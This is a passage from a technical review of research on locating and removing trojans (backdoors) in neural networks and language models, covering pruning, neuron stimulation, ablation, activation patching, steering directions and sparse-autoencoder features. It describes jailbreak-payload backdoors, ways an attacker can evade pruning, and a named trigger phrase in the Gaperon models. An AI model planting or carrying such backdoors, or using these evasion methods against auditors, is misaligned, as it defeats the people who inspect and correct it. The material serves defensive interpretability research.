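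This is zero ablation, and zero is a reasonable value here because a dormant neuron's output is already at or near zero on ordinary inputs. Deleting the neurons cut the attack success rate from 99 to 0 per cent for a face recognition model whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77 to 13 per cent for a speech model, and from 98 to 35 per cent for a traffic sign model.

The experiment did not locate the trojan very precisely. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after the researchers had deleted 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons, many of which were inactive with or without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and has to rely on accuracy on clean inputs to decide when to stop deleting neurons.

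Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could evade pruning by training the network to use the same neurons for both its normal work and the trojan. To counter this, they followed pruning with brief training on clean data, a combination they named fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack success rate to 0 per cent while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4 per cent.

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for artificial brain stimulation, tests the effect of making a single neuron more active, whereas fine-pruning removes neurons. The auditor doesn't know the trigger and may have only one clean image per label. For each image, the method holds the other neurons in a layer at their normal values, varies one neuron's activation v, and measures the output for every label.

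Let Z_t(v; x) be the network's output for label t on image x when the neuron has activation v, and let Z_t(x) be the normal output. The neuron's lift for that label is

$$L_t=\min_{x}\Big[\max_{v} Z_t(v;x)-Z_t(x)\Big]$$

where x ranges over images that do not belong to label t. Taking the minimum over images favours neurons that work on every image, as a trojan's trigger should. The method then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest lift, because a neuron for some ordinary shared feature tends to raise several labels at once.

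For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, the method searches for an image pattern that activates the neuron while changing its neighbours as little as possible. If adding that pattern makes the network give other images the same label, the auditor treats the network as trojaned. The researchers tested 177 trojaned networks and 144 clean ones. On the trojaned networks, the patterns usually redirected all the test images, and never fewer than 77 per cent of them.

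On CIFAR-10, patterns from two of 20 clean networks of one design redirected 80 per cent of images, close to the 90 per cent or more for trojaned networks on that dataset. Some patterns from clean networks looked like antlers and made the network label images as deer. Stimulating a neuron can therefore show that it controls a label, but not that anyone planted the connection.

ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to produce the payload, and its developers acknowledge that this assumption may fail against more advanced attacks. In their tests, they found on average between two and eight such neurons in each type of trojaned network, and a pattern built from any one of them could redirect images. This resembles an OR arrangement, so an auditor who deleted these neurons one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

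### Early layers in a trojaned language model

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, applied these experiments to transformers. They planted the trojans themselves, so they knew the triggers. They began with three-layer toy models trained on strings of positive, negative and neutral words. In these models, a trigger word switched the output from positive to negative. When they ablated any one of the three MLPs by replacing its output with its average output on inputs without the trigger, the trigger no longer produced the negative output.

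They then trained a trojan into GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, so that a three-word phrase made it produce toxic text. They measured attack success as the average probability a separate classifier gave that the model's output was toxic. This was only 0.29 with the trigger, compared with 0.03 without it, so the trojan was weak even before any ablation. The table shows attack success after they ablated single components in the first eight layers. Ablating components in later layers had no significant effect.

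| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating the MLP in layer 1 had the largest effect and eliminated the toxic text, but this result is misleading because the ablation also made the model's language incoherent. Among the remaining components, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, but ablating any one of them alone did not remove the trojan.

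Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered attack success to 0.12, only slightly below the 0.13 for layer 3 alone. If the two had contributed independently, their separate reductions of 0.13 and 0.16 would have added up to the original attack success of 0.29 and eliminated the trojan. Layer 3 may mainly have passed on what layer 2 had written, or other components may have compensated, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

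Attention has to move information about the trigger between positions, but Lamparth and Reuel concluded from the toy models that a trojan can use the untampered model's attention heads without changing them. A search for components that changed during poisoning could therefore miss heads that the payload needs.

To test whether they had found the mechanism, Lamparth and Reuel tried to rebuild it. They replaced an MLP with a much simpler function of the vector h that it receives:

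$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

The directions a_i are those along which the MLP's outputs vary most, and the researchers chose the scaling factors σ_i. In the toy models, one or two directions were enough to reproduce the trojan. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with two directions each raised attack success from 0.12 to 0.19, well below the original 0.29. With other scaling factors, attack success fell to 0.07.

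Because the researchers tuned the scaling factors to reproduce the payload, the replacement could have created a trojan instead of recovering one. To check, they made the same kind of replacement for an attention layer in the toy models and varied its scaling factors even more. This had little effect on the payload, which suggests that the technique doesn't produce a trojan wherever it's used. They also tried to build the trojan into an untampered GPT-2 Medium, but attack success reached only 0.06, even after they edited the vectors for the trigger's tokens.

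Activation patching failed in the toy models. Copying in activations from trigger-free runs removed almost all the negative output. The researchers suspected that the copied activations disrupted the model too much for the results to be meaningful, even though patching is generally less disruptive than ablation.

The researchers also repeated the poisoning several times, each time freezing one MLP during training. Freezing the MLP in layer 22 weakened the resulting trojan about as much as freezing the one in layer 2 (attack success was 0.12 and 0.14, respectively), even though ablating layer 22 in the original model had almost no effect. An ablation study can show where one model's trojan is, but another model trained on the same poisoned data may have it elsewhere.

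### A single direction in vision models

A trojan that involves many components may still have a simple representation in the residual stream they share. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in transformers that classify images. These models cut an image into squares, treat each square as a token, and add a summary token whose final vector determines the label. The researchers knew the triggers and had the poisoned training data.

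They ran each image x with and without its trigger and averaged the difference in activations at every layer l:

$$r^{l}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(x^{l}_{\text{trig}}-x^{l}\big)$$

They then added this direction to all the tokens of clean images in 33 models, and the models assigned the attacker's label to 93.7 per cent of the images. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for only 53.8 per cent. Steering only the summary token was less effective, at 67.6 and 21.3 per cent respectively.

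A stronger test removed the direction from the weights. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, then for every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the researchers computed

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

The edit subtracts the part of each layer's output that lies along r̂, so no layer can write in that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. The attack success rate stayed high for only one type of attack on one dataset, in which the trigger was a fixed picture blended faintly into the whole image. The edited models labelled 64.7 per cent of triggered images correctly, a lower share than for clean images, at least partly because the trigger distorts the picture.

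The layer at which the direction started to work depended on the trigger. For a fixed trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, adding the direction to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. But adding the average effect of a fixed patch to the first layer is almost the same as pasting the patch onto the image, so this early success isn't strong evidence of an internal trojan mechanism. Steering the summary token was more informative. It had almost no effect in the early layers, then became effective over two or three layers.

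That change came earlier with subtle triggers spread over the whole image, such as a slight warping. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that every square of a warped image contains traces of the trigger, so each token can detect it separately. A fixed pattern looks different in each square, so the model needs different detectors for different positions. An auditor who searched only one layer could find one kind of trojan and miss the other.

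The researchers also changed the input instead of the activations. They computed tiny adversarial changes to the pixels of triggered images to alter the model's answer. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 labels, these changes typically returned 20 to 50 per cent of images to their original label. In the later layers, they pushed the activations against the trojan direction, even for many images that did not return to their original label. This supports the finding that the direction matters, without relying on an artificial edit to the network.

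Karayalçin and colleagues do not present the weight edit as a practical defence, because an auditor would have to recover the trigger first. They also do not identify which heads and MLPs compute the direction, whereas the work on language-switching triggers looks for the heads involved.

### Interventions that start without the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, combined a search for a trigger with an intervention on neurons. They assume that the payload is a jailbreak, meaning that the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The defender does not receive the trigger. The method has four steps:

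1. Search for short strings that make the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones.
2. Record the average activation of each MLP neuron on harmful requests with these strings, and on harmless and harmful requests without them.
3. Select neurons whose average differs greatly between the two conditions.
4. Multiply the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor, which weakens them without removing them completely.

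For a neuron with positive activations, step 3 applies two thresholds:

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

For Llama 2, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron whose average activation rose from 2 to 3.5 when the string was present would pass both tests, while one that rose from 10 to 11.5 would fail the second. For some weight matrices, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign.

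The researchers tested five models with four kinds of trojan each. Weakening about 0.1 per cent of the neurons cut the average attack success rate for the original triggers from 65.18 to 2.52 per cent. An existing pruning method, which does not look for trojan neurons, left it at 29.86 per cent. The models kept about 97 per cent of their ordinary performance on average, but scores for coding and conversation collapsed when the researchers scaled the neurons by factors close to zero, so the selected neurons also contributed to ordinary tasks.

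The test was not completely blind, because the search kept a string only if it achieved at least 90 per cent of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. Most of the strings were gibberish unrelated to the original triggers. The search is partly based on a technique for jailbreaking models that have no trojan, so some strings may have been ordinary adversarial inputs. Weakening the neurons that the strings activated still suppressed the effect of the original triggers. These neurons may belong to the trojan or to a more general mechanism for getting past the model's refusals.

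Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, deliberately use such a shared mechanism. They too assume that the defender knows the type of payload but not the trigger. They planted pairs of jailbreak trojans in language models and, for each trigger, computed the average change in activations, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for images. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was often between 0.6 and 0.8.

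A defender might be able to remove a trojan without finding it. They first use 200 examples to plant a dummy trojan with a known trigger and the same type of payload as the unknown one. They then train the model on 200 examples in which the dummy trigger is followed by a refusal. If the two trojans share a mechanism, unlearning the dummy should also disable the unknown one.

The table shows the percentage of 99 harmful requests with the unknown trigger that Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse. The third column is an important comparison because training on refusals might have been enough without the dummy.

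| Unknown trigger | Before treatment | Training on refusals only | Planting and removing a dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| A sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

The dummy therefore made a large difference, especially for the Shakespearean trigger. Llama's score on a test of general helpfulness did not fall in any of the three cases, but Mistral's fell from 4.63 to 4.04 out of 10 when the unknown trigger was the random string.

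Similar activation changes do not prove that two trojans use the same components. Iwahana and colleagues note that trojans with the same payload produce similar outputs, which could explain some of the similarity in activations. The removal experiment is better evidence because unlearning one trojan disabled the other, but it does not identify the shared components.

The method also depends on guessing the payload correctly. Planting and removing a dummy trojan that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak trojan. The researchers also did not test an attacker who deliberately makes the trojan's activation changes unlike those of a likely dummy. If the payload is unknown, they suggest planting and removing several dummies with different payloads, which would take more compute and could reduce the model's general ability.

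## A circuit traced from trigger to output

None of these experiments followed a trojan all the way from its trigger to its payload. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, have come close with a trojan they planted in their own language models.

### A harmless trojan with a clear measure

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They added two harmless trojans during pre-training, using data from the UK AI Security Institute. Each trigger is three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), which studies the models with sparse autoencoders, gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

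One poisoned example starts as an English sentence about software for storing and analysing "large volumes". After the trigger, the sentence continues in French with "de données" ("of data"). Each model's training data included 25,600 examples for each trigger, with each example appearing only once among trillions of tokens. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2 per cent of the time in the smallest model, 98.9 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and 99.3 per cent in the largest. The German trigger was almost as reliable.

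A harmless payload has practical advantages. Training a model to misbehave on a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger, which would blur the comparison between the two. Harmful output is hard to score too, and Lamparth and Reuel needed a separate classifier to judge toxicity. A switch of language shows up directly in the model's scores for the next token. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured it as a difference between average logits:

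$$LD=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F} z_t-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E} z_t$$

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and F and E are sets of typically French and typically English tokens, respectively. In the 8B model, the measure's median was +5.5 with the French trigger and −0.7 without it. The measure is also continuous, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for exploring a network.

### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

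In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues investigated whether the trojans use their own components or the ones that normally determine the output language. They patched activations in models of all three sizes. For the corrupted runs, they replaced the real trigger with one of ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one.

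They first patched the residual stream at each layer and each position in the trigger. The information that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one formed between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. This happened by about layer 4 in the 8B model, which has 32 layers, and within the first four to seven layers in the 24B model, so the deeper network did not need proportionally more layers to recognise the trigger. In the smallest model, the German trigger's signal instead appeared first at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

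Lasnier and colleagues then looked for two sets of attention heads. To find trigger heads, they copied each head's average output on real-trigger prompts into runs with a fake trigger and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find ordinary language heads, they used prompts without triggers. For example, they copied each head's average output on French text into runs on the English version.

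They took the ten strongest heads from each search and compared them with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If X heads appear in both sets of ten, the index is

$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}$$

In the 8B model, the two sets shared five of their ten heads for French (an index of 0.33) and six for German (0.43). Across the three models, the overlap ranged from three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43). Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the ordinary language heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, so the poisoning had not created them.

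The overlap does not show how much the trojans depend on the shared heads. Ablating these heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant ways of producing French because they saw so much of it in training. The 8B model's card, Inria's *Gaperon-1125-8B*, puts French at 24 to 39 per cent of the training tokens, while Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1 per cent. The evidence that a trojan takes over ordinary language heads is therefore stronger for the German trigger than for the French one.

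### Gathering the trigger at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model, using 100 English prompts that end with the trigger. The tokenizer splits each of the trigger's three words into three tokens, making nine in total. The model computes its next token from the vector at the last position, so information from the other eight trigger tokens has to reach that position.

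In the corrupted runs, the researchers replaced the trigger's token vectors with random noise. They restored the last position's vector one layer at a time and calculated the recovery score. Restoring it in the earliest layers recovered almost nothing, because the last token alone does not identify the trigger. The score rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, counting from 0, and most of the signal had reached the last position by layer 7. Restoring all nine positions recovered about 100 per cent even in the earliest layers.

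The effect is spread across many attention heads. The researchers patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 individually, and none recovered more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The ten strongest together accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries. A head that responded only to the tokens' presence would still have shown an effect, but all 128 heads scored close to zero. The median logit difference was −0.5, almost the same as without any trigger. The model preferred French on 12 per cent of the scrambled prompts, compared with 98 per cent of the triggered ones.

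Rearranging whole words made much less difference. The table shows how often each order of the three words switched the output to French.

| Order of the words | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8 |

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in order, and then add the three words' contributions to the last position. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the words should not matter. This fits every row except the last, where the trigger is reversed. The reversed trigger starts with the third word and ends with the first, but the order 3, 1, 2 also starts with the third word, and 2, 3, 1 also ends with the first, so neither change alone can explain the drop. The two-step account remains a hypothesis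 because the patching experiments corrupted the whole trigger and did not trace individual words.

The signal seems to form slightly later here than in Lasnier and colleagues' experiments, and the type of corruption may explain the difference. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47 per cent of the effect, compared with 1 per cent when they replaced it with noise. Noise leaves nothing meaningful at the other trigger positions for the heads in the next few layers to use. From layer 7 onwards, the two kinds of corruption gave recovery scores within about 3 percentage points of each other.

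### A signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position for the rest of the network. Restoring the output of any single MLP between layers 5 and 30 gave a negative recovery score. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the restored output and the corrupted activations around it, and do not conclude that these MLPs suppress French output.

Attention in layer 17 seemed to contribute. Restoring it recovered 22 per cent of the effect on average, but this figure varied widely between prompts. Disabling the layer's heads did not reduce the effect enough to explain their role. Lasnier and colleagues also found that a head in layer 17 was among the strongest for both the French and German triggers.

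To see whether the signal resembled ordinary French, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26. The probability rose to almost 1 only at the last layer.

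Yet the payload depended on the signal throughout those layers. The researchers ran triggered prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the last position's vector with its value from a corrupted run. Vectors from runs corrupted with noise eliminated the preference for French at every layer. Vectors from runs corrupted with ordinary English words, tested at layers 5, 15 and 31, removed about 95 per cent of the effect.

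Here the probes missed information that the model used. An auditor relying on their results from the middle layers would have expected the model to continue in English, but it wrote French. Probes usually have the opposite problem, in that they can detect information the model does not use.

At least one observational method can detect the signal. Antoun and colleagues found individual sparse-autoencoder features that separate triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. They had examples of the trigger to compare with other text, whereas the language probes were trained only to distinguish French from English.

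Kulumba and colleagues propose that the probes fail because the signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, meaning that it doesn't move activations along the line from English to French. They tried to confirm this by taking 30 English sentences and their French translations, subtracting the English activation from the French one in each pair, and averaging the differences. But the differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, they were too inconsistent to define a natural French direction. The researchers acknowledge that these layers have no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to, although their abstract and conclusion still describe it as orthogonal. Their experiments support the narrower finding that probes trained on ordinary French miss a signal the payload depends on.

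Another possible explanation is the probes' training data. In a complete French sentence, the text so far and the next word are both French, so a probe could learn to recognise the language of either one. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English followed by three Latin words, and only the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the text so far would correctly output "English". Sixty sentences are also a small training set for a probe with 4,096 inputs.

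Other work confirms that such readings depend on the probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied different language probes to the same activations in multilingual models. One kind uses the model's own final step to convert an intermediate activation directly into words. Another checks which language's typical activations the activation most resembles. The first kind showed considerably more English, particularly in models with only moderate multilingual ability. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way to tell which probe was right.

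A model may also carry an English signal in its middle layers when no trigger is present. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) patched three models during ordinary translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same basic architecture and number of layers as the 8B Gaperon model, a default towards English took effect around layer 13, and the choice between closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, took effect only around layer 24. A late switch away from English could therefore be a normal part of multilingual generation. It is uncertain whether this applies to French, because in another of the three models the choice of a widely used language written in the Latin alphabet took effect almost as early as the choice of English.

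### Turning the signal into French

The last MLP, in layer 31, turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62 per cent of the effect, nearly three times as much as restoring attention in layer 17. A high score for a late component such as this MLP does not mean that it detects the trigger.

One study found that the trojan reuses ordinary language components, and the other found that its signal does not look like ordinary language. These findings can both be true, because a head could read a vector that no language probe would classify as French and write one that strongly favours French words. The positions of the heads are consistent with this. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes missed the signal most clearly. The trojan may therefore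 have its own way of recognising the trigger and carrying the result forward, but use the model's existing components to produce French.

One measurement partly supports this reading. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of a shared head in layer 27 on French-trigger prompts with its output on ordinary French text. The cosine similarity was 0.37, higher than the values they generally found between French and German outputs but far from a perfect match.

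Neither study tested the reading directly. Ablating the shared heads barely affected French in the 8B model, and in Kulumba and colleagues' patching, attention in layers 27 and 30 had a smaller role than attention in layer 17. They also conclude that the last MLP handles the trojan's signal and ordinary French in the same way. But they only compared activations on ordinary French and did not patch the MLP on it, so they have not shown that it has the same function in both cases.

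### Why the bottleneck is a poor place for a repair

The trojan's whole signal passes through the last position, but the vector there also carries the topic, the grammar and everything else the model needs to choose its next word. Replacing that vector to disable the trojan removes this information too. Kulumba and colleagues found that either kind of corruption could make the output nonsensical. With noise, six of ten test cases produced text such as repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. The researchers did not measure the damage systematically.

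The loss of French in the last few layers is also partly due to how transformers work. The model computes its next token from the last position's final vector, so a large enough change to that vector would disrupt any behaviour. The result is more informative in earlier layers. After the researchers corrupted the last position at layer 15, for example, attention in layer 17 could still draw on the intact trigger tokens at earlier positions, but the French did not return. The model apparently has no second route that can replace the signal at the last position.

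### What this trojan can show about others

Kulumba and colleagues argue that other trojans also require the model to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and change the output, but they don't expect every trojan to use the same circuit. The trojan they traced is a fairly easy case, because its trigger is a fixed phrase and the payload follows immediately. If the trigger were a writing style or the payload appeared several sentences later, the signal might not gather at a single position. The German trigger in the same model gave results too noisy to interpret, so the three-phase account is based on one trigger in one model.

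*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which other payloads might share the mechanism. It covers eight harmless trojans across six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Two trojans switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others.

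In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trojan or either of the letter-case trojans also suppressed the French one, but further training on text without triggers did not. Removing the "BOB" trojan left the French one almost unchanged, and removing trojans of other types did little to weaken the trojans that insert a fixed sentence. A language switch may therefore have more in common with other payloads that change the form of a whole text than with a payload that inserts a fixed sentence. As with the dummy trojans that Iwahana and colleagues planted, these results do not identify the components involved. All eight triggers were fixed three-word sequences, so the experiment provides no evidence about triggers that depend on style or meaning.

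## Testing whether features that detect a trigger also control the behaviour

Corrupting the whole vector at the last position switches off the French trojan, but it can also turn the text into nonsense. A cleaner repair would remove only the trojan's signal from that vector. Antoun and colleagues attempted this in the same Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions. They also found that the directions that best detect the trigger often did not control the output language.

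### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The case for sparse autoencoders starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). A residual-stream vector in the 8B Gaperon model has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere little as long as few are active at once.

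An autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder f turns an activation x into a list of feature activations h, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

$$h=f(x),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here d_j is the fixed direction of feature j and b is a constant vector. A feature fires on a token when h_j is above zero. Training has to keep the reconstruction x̂ close to x while letting few features fire, so a typical objective is to minimise

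$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_0$$

where ‖h‖₀ is the number of features that fire and λ sets the penalty for each one. Antoun and colleagues mainly used a design called JumpReLU, in which a feature fires only if the encoder's raw value for it exceeds a threshold.

For the 8B model, the researchers used dictionaries of 32,768 or 131,072 features and aimed for about one or five active features per token. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream, the output of an MLP and the output of a layer's attention heads. They trained each on 4 billion tokens from the mixture used to train the models, in which about 0.02 per cent of the data contained a trigger. An enriched version of the mixture raised that share to about 1 per cent.

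### A protocol that separates detection from control

The researchers ran the following test for each trigger and each autoencoder:

1. Collect 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate into the target language, and 100,000 samples of the training mixture with all triggers removed.
2. Record which features fire at the trigger's last token, and which fire on the tokens of the other two sets.
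3. Rank the features by F1, a score for how well their firing separates triggered prompts from the rest, and keep up to ten candidates.
4. Run the model on triggered prompts with the reconstruction x̂ in place of x. Continue with the ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half of them.
5. Set the candidates to zero in the reconstruction and measure how far the switching rate falls.
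6. Add each candidate's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger, and measure how often the model switches.

F1 combines precision P, the share of a feature's firings that come from triggered prompts, with recall R, the share of triggered prompts on which it fires:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One feature at layer 15 fired on every prompt with the French trigger, so its recall was 1. Slightly more than half of its firings were on control text, which gave it a precision of 0.487 and an F1 of 0.655.

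The controls included translation requests because a feature for French, or for translation in general, would also separate triggered prompts from ordinary English. They did not include fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used for patching. A feature that responds to any similar Latin phrase could therefore still score well, since such phrases are rare in the control text.

For a set S of candidates, the ablation in step 5 replaces the activation with

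$$\hat x_{\setminus S}=b+\sum_{j\notin S}h_j d_j$$

The check in step 4 is necessary because x̂ is only an approximation. If the reconstruction has already lost the trojan's signal, the French disappears before anyone removes a feature, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the ablation.

Step 6 changes the activation to

$$x'=x+\alpha\,m_j d_j$$

where α is a chosen strength between 0.5 and 4, and m_j is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. Both interventions used 100 prompts of 32 tokens, and an automatic language identifier judged the continuations.

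Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score, and a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it induces one. A feature must be both to count as a candidate for the trojan's mechanism.

### Detectors everywhere, control in the residual stream

The features controlled the behaviour most strongly at layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on the enriched text. Each row of the table describes one autoencoder, and the last three columns show the share of prompts on which the model wrote in the target language.

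| Trigger and site | Best F1 | Triggered, after reconstruction | Triggered, after ablation | Clean, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| German, MLP | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

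Some residual-stream autoencoders at this layer also reached an F1 of 1.000. For French, however, both of these failed the check in step 4 because the model never switched to French with the reconstruction in place. An autoencoder can therefore have a feature that detects the trigger perfectly and still be useless for ablation.

These features detect the trigger very well. The residual-stream feature with an F1 of 0.999 fired 5,000 times on triggered prompts and about ten times on control text. If those ten firings came from different documents, the false-alarm rate was about one document in 10,000. That is much lower than the rate for most of the detectors described earlier, but if only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, there would still be about 100 false alarms for every true one.

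The attention and MLP features failed this test because most of the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7. Deleting a feature from what attention or the MLP adds at layer 15 doesn't remove that signal. These features apparently respond to the trigger without carrying its effect. The result doesn't rule out control by attention features in the layers that assemble the signal, because Antoun and colleagues trained the 8B model's attention and MLP autoencoders only at layers 15 and 26.

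The successful ablation may also be less precise than it looks. The two residual-stream rows come from the same autoencoder, which was trained with a target of about one active feature per token. If the detector was the only feature active at the trigger's last token, zeroing it left only the constant b, which is close to erasing the activation at that position. Removing only the best feature produced most of the effect, lowering the French rate by 0.67 (0.79 for the full ablation) and the German rate by 0.90 (0.92 for the full ablation). After the full ablation, the model wrote English on 89 per cent of the French-trigger prompts and 97 per cent of the German ones. A language identifier doesn't test whether that English made sense, although one published continuation stayed on the topic of schools.

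Whether a search finds a feature that controls the behaviour also depends on the design of the autoencoder. With a second design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, the best French detector at layer 15 again reached an F1 of 1.000, but ablation lowered the French rate by at most 0.06 and steering reached only 0.02. The model was the same, so a failed search may reflect a poor dictionary rather than the absence of a controllable signal.

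Probes show a similar gap between detection and control. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, 2026) tried to use steering to switch off the trojans in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from the questions in Anthropic's post on sleeper agents worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better.

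### Why German was easier to suppress than to induce

Ablating the features removed the German trojan completely, but adding the same features to clean prompts never produced German at layer 15 with these autoencoders. In a separate set of runs, steering reached at most 0.01 for German at any layer tested, compared with 0.54 for French at layer 22.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to how little German the models saw in training. Suppressing a language switch only requires disrupting a state the trigger has already set up, whereas inducing a switch requires a single direction to create the whole state from an English prompt. That should be easier for a language the model knows well.

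Their own results cast doubt on this as a full explanation. In a later test with autoencoders trained on data without triggers, adding a single residual-stream feature made the model write German on 93 per cent of clean prompts. Steering along one direction can therefore make the model write German, even though steering along the directions that detect the trigger does not.

Steering with a good detector may fail partly because the added vector is too small. Steering multiplies a feature's direction by m_j, the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. A near-perfect detector hardly ever fires on clean prompts, so m_j should be close to zero and steering would add almost nothing. In the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model, steering at layer 8 produced French on 98 per cent of clean prompts with an autoencoder trained on the ordinary mixture, but on no more than 4 per cent with one trained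 on the enriched text. This fits the explanation, since enrichment tends to make the features more selective. Failed steering is therefore weaker evidence than failed ablation that a detector does not control the behaviour.

Another difficulty is that feature 11807 was the best detector for both triggers in the successful layer-15 autoencoder, so adding it could not specify which language the model should write. French had a second fairly selective feature, with an F1 of 0.655, but no other feature in that autoencoder had an F1 above 0.5 for German. Steering also failed with a larger dictionary that did contain a separate German detector, so a missing German feature can't be the only cause.

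### Features that reflect a choice already made

At the output of layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its firings were on those prompts. It mostly promoted common French function words. Steering with any of the layer's three candidates produced French on at most 3 per cent of clean prompts. Removing all three did not suppress the trojan; the French rate went from 0.71 to 0.77.

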